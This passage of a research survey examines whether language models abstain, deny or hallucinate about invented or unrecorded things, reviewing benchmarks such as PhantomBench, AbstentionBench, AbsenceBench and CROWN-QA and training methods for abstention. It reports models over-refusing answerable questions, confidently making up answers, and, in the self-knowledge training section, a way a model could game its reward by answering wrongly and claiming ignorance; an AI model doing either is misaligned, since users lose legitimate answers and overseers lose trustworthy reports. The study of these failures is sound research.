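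The low hallucination rate for existence questions may also overstate how often the models doubted the names. A model that answers "no" whenever it is unsure would score well on those questions, and Song and colleagues found a bias toward "no" in some models. Testing the model on obscure real names would expose this bias, because "no" would then be wrong.

### Do models abstain only on invented things?

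A model can avoid hallucinating about invented things by declining most questions. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked about real things, some with at least 500 matches in Dolma and others with no more than 15. Many of the models abstained much more on invented names than on common ones, so they weren't declining everything. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which abstained most on invented names, also tended to abstain more on common ones, so their good scores may be partly due to a general tendency to abstain.

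Models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they abstain. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asked models to describe real things, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of them correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of the questions it was supposed to answer.

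The same model can also behave differently from one test to another. GPT-OSS 20B declined to answer 56% of the questions in *KGHaluBench*, all of them about real things, but made up answers to most of PhantomBench's questions about what invented things were and where they came from. The tests used different prompts and possibly different settings, so neither result shows how cautious the model is in general.

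Models treated rare real things much as they treated invented ones. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name. The rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with those for rare names and 0.32 with those for common names. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones, which are harder to test because a grader needs to know the right answers.

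That similarity is a concern for the lack-of-knowledge inference. Brzezinka's probes also distinguished famous names from obscure ones better than obscure names from invented ones. If a model can't tell an obscure festival from a nonexistent one, it should abstain on both rather than deny that either exists. PhantomBench can't show how often models deny that rare real things exist, because its judge counts those false denials as abstentions.

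Jung and Gonen further sorted the abstentions into five groups, but none was specifically for outright denials that the thing exists. The closest group covers responses that express uncertainty or can't confirm that the thing exists. The other four cover assuming a spelling mistake, asking for context, guessing from the parts of the name, and treating the thing as real while declining to give the detail requested.

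### False claims about real people

A question can also have a false premise when everything it names is real. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 questions in German that placed a party leader at a rival party's conference. One asked whether the audience had failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a leader of the centre-left SPD, spoke at the conference of the centre-right CDU, though he had given no speech there.

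The researchers asked three models each question three times and read the answers themselves. GPT-4o rejected the false premise 84% of the time, Llama 3 8B 16% and Mistral 7B 2%. Mistral accepted the premise in 92% of its answers.

In half the questions, the politician did something ordinary for a conference, such as giving a speech, and in the rest, something odd, such as singing karaoke or putting on a magic show. GPT-4o rejected 94% of the odd premises but 74% of the ordinary ones. Llama rejected 20% of the odd premises and 11% of the ordinary ones.

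We would expect this from a model that makes lack-of-knowledge inferences, since newspapers would be more likely to report a party leader's magic show at a rival conference than a speech there. But the magic show is also less likely to have happened, so a model could reject it for that reason alone. GPT-4o's answer about Klingbeil mentioned that leading politicians don't usually speak at rival parties' conferences, which is a reason to think the speech unlikely whether or not the model would have heard about it.

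Sieker and colleagues also varied the grammar, but every version presupposed the event. Asking directly whether Klingbeil had spoken at the CDU conference would have shown how much the presupposition mattered.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Another line of research uses questions that have no known answer, sometimes called known unknowns. Two early datasets, SelfAware (Yin et al., 2023) and Known Unknown Questions (Amayuelas et al., 2023), test whether models abstain from answering them.

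Questions that nobody can answer don't necessarily test whether a model can detect gaps in its own knowledge. For example, Shakespeare's biographers often mention that nobody knows what he was doing for several years before he became established in London, so a model can learn this from their writing like any other fact. But training text doesn't record which facts a model failed to learn, such as the name of a particular deputy mayor, so the model has to detect those gaps itself.

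The best response to the question about Shakespeare is that nobody knows. For the deputy mayor, the model should respond that it doesn't know, although someone else probably does. If it responds that nobody knows, it wrongly assumes that other people don't know either. An invented battle differs from both cases because there is no fact for anyone to know.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Besides known unknowns and false premises, these include subjective questions, unclear questions, questions whose answers may have changed since a model's training, and problems that lack essential information. For example, nobody can calculate a dog's dose from "5mg/kg" without knowing the dog's weight.

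The 20 models tested varied widely. Some abstained almost perfectly on one set of known unknowns but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details, so a model's success on one type of question is a poor guide to its success on another. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average.

Kirichenko and colleagues also counted responses that pointed out a false premise as abstentions, so even a perfect judge following their instructions would not have distinguished a denial from "I don't know". The judge they used, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

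### Reasoning and abstention

Models that reason before answering can be worse at declining unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models from which developers had made them. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have, and did worse even on mathematics and science questions, which made up much of their training. They often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

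Longer reasoning generally made these models more accurate on problems that had an answer, but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse. Their written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

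Like Kalai and colleagues, Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for answering when they should abstain. They found some support for this in the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training. Abstention generally improved during the earlier stages, then fell after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

Their main comparison covers only two open reasoning models, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. PhantomBench's results are also mixed. GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less with medium reasoning than with low, but with medium it often reached the length limit before answering. On one type of question it finished only 25% of its responses, and Jung and Gonen excluded the rest. The questions it didn't finish answering could have been the ones most likely to produce a hallucination.

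Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt listing situations in which models should not give a definite answer. Both reasoning and ordinary models then abstained more often when they should have, and unnecessary abstentions did not rise much.

### The latest models

The models in PhantomBench and AbstentionBench are well behind the best models of December 2026. The most useful recent scores come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis. Its first version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 subjects. Models had no web access and were told that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer.

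The test has two main scores. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right in 2025, the joint highest, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best index, at 4.8, and only two other models had an index above zero.

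Scores have since risen a great deal. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the actual improvement is even larger. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking with 44, followed by Fable 5.1 with 43.

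Models can get similar indexes with very different hallucination rates. Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, so its index of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong and has a hallucination rate close to 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is much more likely to abstain when it can't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of just 4%, so a very capable model can abstain reliably.

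A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in the earlier ranking, at 1%. This means it almost never gave a wrong answer to the questions it couldn't get right. A model can achieve this by declining nearly every question.

Some recent Claude models have become more likely to guess. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 had a higher index than its predecessor, but that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, describes a similar change. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on its own measure, down from 12.2% (The Next Web, 2026). That figure isn't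 comparable with the AA-Omniscience rates, which come from a different test.

All the AA-Omniscience questions concern real facts, so a model never needs to deny that something exists. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, by Münch, Safaei and colleagues, provides some evidence on invented names, using 200 made-up names for microbes. A quarter consist of ordinary English words, such as "Blue Apple". Others are harder to spot because they combine a real genus with an invented species, as in "Escherichia phantasmus".

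The researchers asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each microbe as limited, intermediate or extensive, and some versions of the question also allowed "NA". Leading models chose intermediate or extensive in at most 0.5% of their answers, and the weakest in about 65%. The leading models did very well, but the question asked how much they knew, which gave them a chance to report limited knowledge. They might do worse if asked which antibiotics kill *Escherichia phantasmus*.

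### A measure of how real something seems

A numerical score can show doubt that a "yes" or "no" would hide. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) gave models unfinished text about made-up names, such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". They calculated the probability of "real" relative to "fictional" as the next word, as Fu and colleagues did with "yes" and "no", and averaged this score over several wordings.

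Researchers compared real things such as penicillin, well-known fictional ones such as the Millennium Falcon, and names they had invented. In Qwen3-14B, the average score for real things was 87 percentage points higher than for the invented names. In Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 78 points.

Developers sometimes give a model a new belief by training it on invented documents in which the belief is true. Nutter and colleagues developed the measure to study a side effect of this training. When they trained the chat models this way, the gap fell to 31 points in Qwen and 23 in Llama. The models had begun to treat made-up things as real, including things the documents never mentioned. Qwen's score for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. When they instead trained the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model, the gap remained much larger, at 70 points in Qwen and 66 in Llama.

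Probes on Qwen's activations also showed the gap shrinking, but here it shrank mainly because the scores for real things fell, from 76% to 60%. The scores for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. The model's answers and its activations evidently measure slightly different things.

The only answer options are also "real" and "fictional", so a low score for tavoxidine might reflect an inference that such a drug would be familiar if it existed, or just the unfamiliar name. Asking about Pineworth as a country and then as a village could distinguish these explanations, because a model that takes h into account should give the village a higher score.

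## Inferring absence from a supplied list or document

People often ask a language model whether something is missing from a text they supply, such as whether a drug's warnings mention kidney disease. The model must notice that the item isn't there and then judge whether the text would have included it, which is much the same inference it would make from memory.

Inferring absence from a supplied list is easier to study than inferring it from a model's own knowledge, because the tester can see the evidence. Nobody knows exactly what share of the facts about Canadian prime ministers a commercial model has learned, but a tester can delete an entry from a list and know that it is gone. The tester can also present the same entries as a complete record or as a selection, which changes only what a missing entry implies.

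### Finding missing lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed code changes from GitHub. A simple program could solve the task by comparing the two versions line by line.

A model could name every missing line by copying out the whole original, so the researchers used a score that also penalises wrong lines. If P is the share of the listed lines that really were missing, and R is the share of the missing lines that the model listed, the score is

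F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, a model that lists all ten missing lines and ten that are not missing has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. The table shows the scores of four of the models.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
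| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3% | 37.7% | 28.7% | 30.6% |

Models were much better at finding additions than deletions. The three models tested on inserted lines from Harry Potter scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code changes.

They suggest that attention heads can copy information from the tokens of an inserted line, while a deleted line leaves no tokens to copy from. To test this, they put the label "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Average scores rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, but less.

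The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the labels would help a person too. Each label shows where a gap is and how many lines are missing, so the model only has to copy the right lines from the original.

Later results suggest that models can overcome the obstacle posed by attention. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a study of how to make AI evaluations easier to reproduce, reran the test on Claude Sonnet 4. With the original prompts, the model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. In the first run, the model had scored only 71% across all the documents. That rose to 96% after the researchers split the work into smaller batches, checked that the outputs were complete and in order, and reran some batches. Some of the early failures therefore came from how they ran the test.

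Claude Sonnet 4 still scored only 45% on code changes, and 23% with a more general prompt. With the original prompts, it listed 99.9% of the missing lines, but also many that weren't missing. On average, it listed 13 lines when fewer than four were gone.

Newer models may do better still, but in June 2026 the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* listed only the original 14 models.

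### Gaps without an original to compare

Most users who want to know what a document leaves out don't have a complete version to compare it with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, in which a model checks a doctor's notes against a transcript of the consultation. The transcript contains the missing fact, but usually words it differently than a note would and surrounds it with many details that a good note would omit.

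The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by one error and tried eight ways of asking a model to score them. The models gave the flawed note the lower score 79 to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63% of the time when a fact was missing (chance is 50%). Changing the wording of the request or taking several votes did not make the models useful at finding omissions. Labelling the gaps wasn't possible without already knowing where they were.

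Having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one did help, which gave it definite items to look for. A system that did this in separate steps flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt for the same procedure flagged 37% and 6.2%. Both missed most of the notes with omissions.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance when models reviewed answer keys. The models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times more often than wrongly omitted ones. A reviewer can question an extra answer by reading it, but has to think of a missing answer before noticing that it isn't there.

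These failures are less worrying for the lack-of-knowledge inference than they look, because the model is told what to look for, such as whether a prime minister won a medal. It doesn't have to find an unspecified gap, so the harder problem is deciding what to conclude when it finds nothing.

### When a list justifies "no"

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called CROWN-QA, whose questions are about items that never appear in the supplied text. The model must decide whether an item's absence justifies answering "no" or only "unknown".

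In one of their examples, the question is whether any paper in any track of a conference called MLConf 2024 had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model gets a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The titles are the same each time, but their source changes.

| Source of the titles | Correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| The official index for the whole conference | No |
| The top 20 results of a keyword search | Unknown |
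| The official index for the main track only | Unknown |

An index of the whole conference would include any paper presented there. A keyword search might miss the paper, and a complete index of the main track would omit it if it appeared in another track.

Min and colleagues use the term "over-closure" for when a model applies the closed-world assumption to an incomplete list, answering "no" although the list doesn't cover everything the question asks about. Under-closure is the opposite error, where the model answers "unknown" even though the list does cover it all.

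In the earlier formula, h is the chance that the title would be on the list if the paper existed, and it depends on the source. Suppose there was a 20% chance beforehand that the conference had such a paper. With the full index, h is 1, so a missing title lowers that chance to zero. If half of all papers are in the main track, h is 0.5 for the main-track index, and a missing title lowers the chance to about 11%. With the penalties used earlier, "unknown" is then the slightly better answer.

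But if nine papers in ten are in the main track, the chance falls to 2.4% and "no" becomes the better answer. CROWN-QA would still mark "no" wrong, because it accepts that answer only when the list rules the paper out. This standard makes the answers easy to grade, but some over-closure could be a sensible response to the odds.

### How often models answered "no" too soon

The main part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 pairs of made-up examples about conference papers, student records, grants, drug warnings and legal rules. Both examples in a pair ask the same question and list the same facts, but only one has a source that fully covers what the question asks about. In half the pairs, the other example's source is incomplete, such as the results of a keyword search. In the rest, it is complete but covers something narrower than the question or different from it, such as an index of only main-track papers.

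When the prompt didn't explain what justified a "no", three small models over-closed more often than they under-closed. Qwen3.5-9B over-closed on 37.2% of the examples where the right answer was "unknown", Claude Haiku 4.5 on 40.8% and Gemma-4-12B on 76.0%. Their under-closure rates were 21.6%, 11.8% and 0.9%, respectively.

Gemma had a low under-closure rate because it answered "no" to nearly everything, which is always right when the source is complete. The low rate therefore doesn't show that it was good at recognising complete sources. Counting only the pairs in which a model got both answers right avoids this problem. Qwen got both right in 43% of pairs, Haiku in 48% and Gemma in 23%, compared with 25% expected from random answers.

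Partial sources were harder than sources with the wrong scope. Haiku got 69% of pairs right when the second source was complete but had the wrong scope, and 26% when it was partial. It seems to have been better at noticing that "main track" was narrower than "all tracks" than at noticing that a list might leave things out.

### Coverage that the reader has to infer

Min and colleagues also varied how the text indicated its coverage. Some examples stated outright that a list was complete, some paraphrased this, and in others the only clue was the kind of source. The question in one pair was whether MLConf 2025 had published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Three titles followed, described in one version as coming from the proceedings' "master index" and in the other from their "highlights digest". Only the master index should list every paper. A fourth set mentioned a complete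 source prominently but didn't show that the listed facts covered the question.

The next table covers pairs with one complete and one partial source. It shows how often the models got both answers right when the prompt explained the rule and asked them to reason step by step.

| How the text indicated coverage | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated outright | 94.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
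| Paraphrased | 97.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Implied by the kind of source | 8.7% | 15.1% | 6.4% |
| Mentioned a complete source as a distraction | 33.3% | 75.6% | 61.5% |

These models could therefore apply the rule almost perfectly when the text stated how complete it was, but they failed when they had to infer this from a phrase like "highlights digest".

Across the four main prompts, the models were right on 82.4 to 100% of implicitly complete sources, but on only 0 to 27.9% of implicitly partial ones. Min and colleagues take this to mean that models often recognise complete sources, but the models answered "no" almost as often for partial ones. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku answered "no" for 93% of complete sources and 78% of partial ones, and Gemma for 99% and 93%.

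The models did about as badly with "highlights digest" and "activity feed" as with "briefing summary", though the first two are harder to mistake for complete records. This weakens the objection that the clues were too vague. The objection has some basis, because the researchers set the correct answers when they built the examples, without surveying how people read them, and a "briefing summary" of a short list might well include everything on it.

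### Trading one error for the other

Changing the prompt altered both kinds of error. Each cell below gives the over-closure rate followed by the under-closure rate.

| Prompt | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| Rule | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
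| Rule and advice to answer "unknown" if unsure | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule and a second look at the answer | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |

Advising Qwen to answer "unknown" if unsure halved its over-closure compared with the rule alone, but more than doubled its under-closure. Qwen answered "unknown" more often but did not get much better at telling the cases apart. Asking for a second look made Qwen more likely to answer "unknown" and Gemma more likely to answer "no".

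Step-by-step reasoning combined with the rule raised the share of pairs with two right answers to 68% for Qwen, 80% for Haiku and 71% for Gemma, far above their scores with no rule. Min and colleagues' conclusion that prompting mostly redistributes the errors is therefore a little too pessimistic about step-by-step reasoning. But almost none of the improvement came from examples that only implied their coverage.

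The researchers also asked the models to write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered and whether the evidence was complete for the question. When the final judgment was wrong, they used a program to find the first mistake. The description of the evidence was the most common place for it, accounting for 45% of Haiku's errors, 50% of Qwen's and 72% of Gemma's. This is consistent with the models having difficulty judging coverage, though what a model writes down may not be what determined its answer.

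### Conference proceedings and drug labels

To see whether the problem was limited to made-up examples, Min and colleagues built 533 more sets from real conference proceedings and US drug labels. For the proceedings, each question was about two collections of papers. The model saw all the titles from both collections, all from one, or only some from each. The table shows how often the models were right with the rule and step-by-step reasoning.

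| Titles shown | Correct answer | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All from both collections | No | 88.7% | 100% | 100% |
| All from one collection | Unknown | 99.6% | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Some from each collection | Unknown | 66.5% | 27.8% | 3.4% |

Partial lists were again the hardest. The models nearly always noticed when an entire collection was missing, but Haiku and Gemma usually answered "no" when only part of each collection was included.

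The drug labels show how much an explicit statement helps. One question asked whether atropine's warnings section contained the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". In one version, the model saw only the label's highlights, which state that they omit some of the information needed to use the drug. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the three models correctly answered "unknown" to such questions 85 to 100% of the time.

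Real documents also made the models more sensitive to the prompt. When the prompt gave the rule but didn't ask for reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, even when it had all the titles. Gemma answered "no" to nearly every one, so neither model was distinguishing complete lists from incomplete ones.

### From documents to memory

A model answering from memory has no statement that its knowledge of a subject is complete, so it has to rely on indirect cues, such as how famous the subject is or how much else it can recall. The models tested in CROWN-QA did worst when the cues were indirect. If the same weakness affects memory, a model would tend to overestimate h and deny claims when it should abstain, as ChatGPT did with the capture of Maduro.

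That step from documents to memory is uncertain. A model reading a list can see every entry, so the only doubt is what the list left out, but a model searching its memory may also fail to recall a fact it has encoded. However, post-training on many questions could teach a model which kinds of fact it usually knows, even if it can't interpret the words "highlights digest". Whether models can estimate their own coverage remains an open question, and testing them on a supplied document can't answer it.

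Larger models may also be better at inferring coverage. Min and colleagues tested only small ones and allowed them only two answers. In an ordinary conversation, a model could say that the highlights don't mention a paper but might have left it out, which would be more useful than either answer.

A more direct comparison would test the same material from memory and in the prompt. Researchers could invent a conference and train one model on documents that present its titles as a master index, and another on documents that present them as a highlights digest. They could then ask each model whether the conference included a title that appears in neither, with and without the document in the prompt. If the models answered "no" only for the master index with the document in the prompt, but for both lists from memory, they would not have retained how complete their sources were.

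## Training models to respond to gaps in their knowledge

Developers could try to teach the lack-of-knowledge inference in post-training, but the usual right-or-wrong scoring favors guessing. If a model has a 20% chance of correctly guessing the name of a town's deputy mayor, a guess scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

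Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and an abstention may still score lower than a passable answer with made-up details. Human feedback also discourages models from expressing uncertainty. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

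### Penalties for wrong answers

Penalizing wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is more than zero only when p is above L/(1 + L). With L = 1, the guess about the deputy mayor earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with L = 3 and 90% with L = 9. Setting L = 9 gives the same trade-off as in the earlier medal example, where a wrong answer lost 10 points and abstaining lost 1, because only the differences between the scores matter.

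Examiners have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed.

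On ordinary questions, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than abstaining every time.

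This scoring could also reward the lack-of-knowledge inference, because "no" counts as an answer to a yes-or-no question. On a test that mixed memorable claims with forgettable ones, a penalty of 9 would favour answering "no" about the prime minister's medal and abstaining about the deputy mayor's. The training methods below don't mix claims in this way.

### From "I don't know" labels to rewards

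Early attempts relied on fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The choice of examples matters. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on facts the models had not learned in pretraining. According to Kalai and colleagues, such training can reduce hallucination at first but increase it later. One explanation is that the model is trained to give specific answers to questions it knows nothing about, and learns to do the same on other questions.

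Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. The model makes up specific answers if those responses were specific answers, and abstains if they were "I don't know".

R-Tuning, also from 2024, uses a model's mistakes to decide which examples should express uncertainty. It compares the model's response to each training question with the correct answer. It keeps the correct answer for questions the model got right and replaces it with a response such as "I don't know" for the rest. Two models can therefore get different training examples from the same questions.

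This sorting is flawed because a model may get a question wrong even though it has encoded the fact, as Calderon and colleagues showed, and because the labels go out of date when the model learns something new. R-Tuning also teaches the model to respond to every gap in the same kind of way, however famous the missing fact would have been.

Many newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *TIAR* (2026) describes this shift from labelled examples to rewards. Fu and colleagues also ended their feeling-of-knowing training with a stage of reinforcement learning.

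Adding a reward for abstention can backfire. Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, giving six wrong answers and two abstentions. A common method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Each abstention then gets a score of about 1.7, even if its reward was barely higher than a wrong answer's, because the division cancels out the size of the difference.

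*KARL* (2026) reports that groups of responses containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate early in training and push models into an "abstention trap", where their accuracy stops improving and can fall. If a model abstains in all eight responses to a question, the rewards no longer differ and it learns nothing more from that question.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstention could substantially reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) criticises methods that reward a generic "I don't know" and trains a small model to follow its refusal with a useful clarification. This is closer to what a user needs, since "I don't know" means something quite different depending on whether the model would expect to know the answer.

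### Rewarding accurate self-knowledge

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether they could answer trivia questions. They asked the model each question in one conversation and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. The reward depended on both responses.

| Answer to the question | Model says it knows | Model says it doesn't know |
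| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

Saying "no" always earns 1 point, while saying "yes" earns an average of 2p points, where p is the model's probability of answering correctly, so "yes" is the better response when p is above 50%. The points for right answers stop a model from cheating by answering everything wrongly and saying that it knew nothing, which would earn full marks if the reward depended only on accurate self-reports.

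Because the reward combined two separate conversations, Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy instead of the usual training method. They made copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, moved the original towards the changes that scored well, and repeated the process.

Measuring self-knowledge is harder than it sounds. Gemini 3 Flash's self-reports matched its performance on 91% of questions, but it answered 93% correctly and claimed to know 96%, so it could have matched about as often by always saying "yes". Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology:

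d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of right answers that the model marks as known, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that it marks as known. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so d′ is zero when the two rates are equal.

Before training, Qwen2.5 3B claimed to know about 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, for a d′ of 0.29. After training, the rates were about 71% and 31%, and d′ was 1.02. Across five small open models, d′ ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 before training and from 0.89 to 1.02 after. For comparison, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.95, though both answered far more questions correctly.

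### Did the self-knowledge transfer?

Park and colleagues next gave the models a prompt that had not appeared in the training. It contained the question and an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. For Qwen2.5 3B, the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or declined to answer when it would have been wrong rose from 60% to 78%. The share rose by 12 points for the 1.5B version and 7 points for the 7B version. Park and colleagues also report improvements on other sets of questions and in other languages.

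The evidence is weaker for newly learned facts. Qwen2.5 1.5B first learned half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then received the self-knowledge training using only ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which the paper interprets as a sign of a link between the model's self-reports and its new knowledge.

Their other figures suggest a less encouraging explanation, that the higher d′ depends on the very few times the model said it knew the answer. The model answered 51.1% of the fictional questions correctly, and its self-reports matched its performance on 49.0% of them. A model that always said it didn't know would have matched on 48.9%. If all the figures cover the same questions, the model must have said it didn't know the answer to nearly every one, including those it had just learned to answer.

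Even a model that knew exactly what it does and doesn't know would have only part of what the inference requires, because this training gives it no reason to treat the prime minister's medal differently from the deputy mayor's.

### Learning about a parallel universe

Dates affect h, and one training method teaches models to respond differently depending on when an event supposedly happened. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted to add new facts to models. To avoid facts a model might already have learned, they invented 41 events set between 2030 and 2035, including a football World Cup, a British election and several natural disasters.

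GPT-4.1 wrote news articles about these events, and the researchers trained smaller models on the articles. They then used preference training, which shows a model two responses to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For events in the articles, the preferred response answered the question. The rejected responses included made-up answers, unnecessary abstentions, and wrong conclusions that a disaster had never happened.

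About 40% of the pairs written for this training concerned things the articles did not cover. In these pairs, the rejected response confidently made something up, and the preferred response depended on what was missing.

| Subject of the question | Preferred response |
| --- | --- |
| Another invented event, dated 2030–2035 | There is no record of such an event |
| Another invented event, dated 2036 or later | The event is after the knowledge cutoff of December 2035 |
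| A very specific detail of an event in the articles, such as the temperature that day | The event happened, but the available information is not detailed enough |

The researchers tested abstention with 258 questions of these kinds. The table shows how often three models abstained before training, after training on the invented events alone, and after training that also included general examples of good responses. The trained models had learned 542 new facts.

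| Model | Before training | Events only | Events and general examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

The full training slightly increased abstention in Llama, increased it more in Gemma and reduced it in OLMo. The models already abstained on most of these questions before training, perhaps because every event from 2030 onwards was in their future.

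These scores combine all three kinds of question and don't show whether the models gave the right reason for abstaining. A model that always replied that an event was after its cutoff would score 100%, although that reply would be wrong for any event dated 2032.

### The inference or two templates?

To choose between the first two responses, a model must distinguish events it has learned about from events it has not, and treat a gap differently if the event happened after its cutoff. The questions about tiny details add another useful contrast, because news articles are much less likely to mention the temperature on the day of a typhoon than the typhoon itself.

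But a model could produce all the preferred responses with simple rules. If it has no information about an event, it can reply "no record" for years up to 2035 and "after my cutoff" from 2036, without estimating how likely the articles were to cover the event. An invented World Cup and an invented landslide on a country road would get the same response if both were dated 2032, although only the World Cup, if real, would almost certainly have been covered.

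Nor does the training reward a denial. The examples teach different forms of abstention and leave out the final step of the inference.

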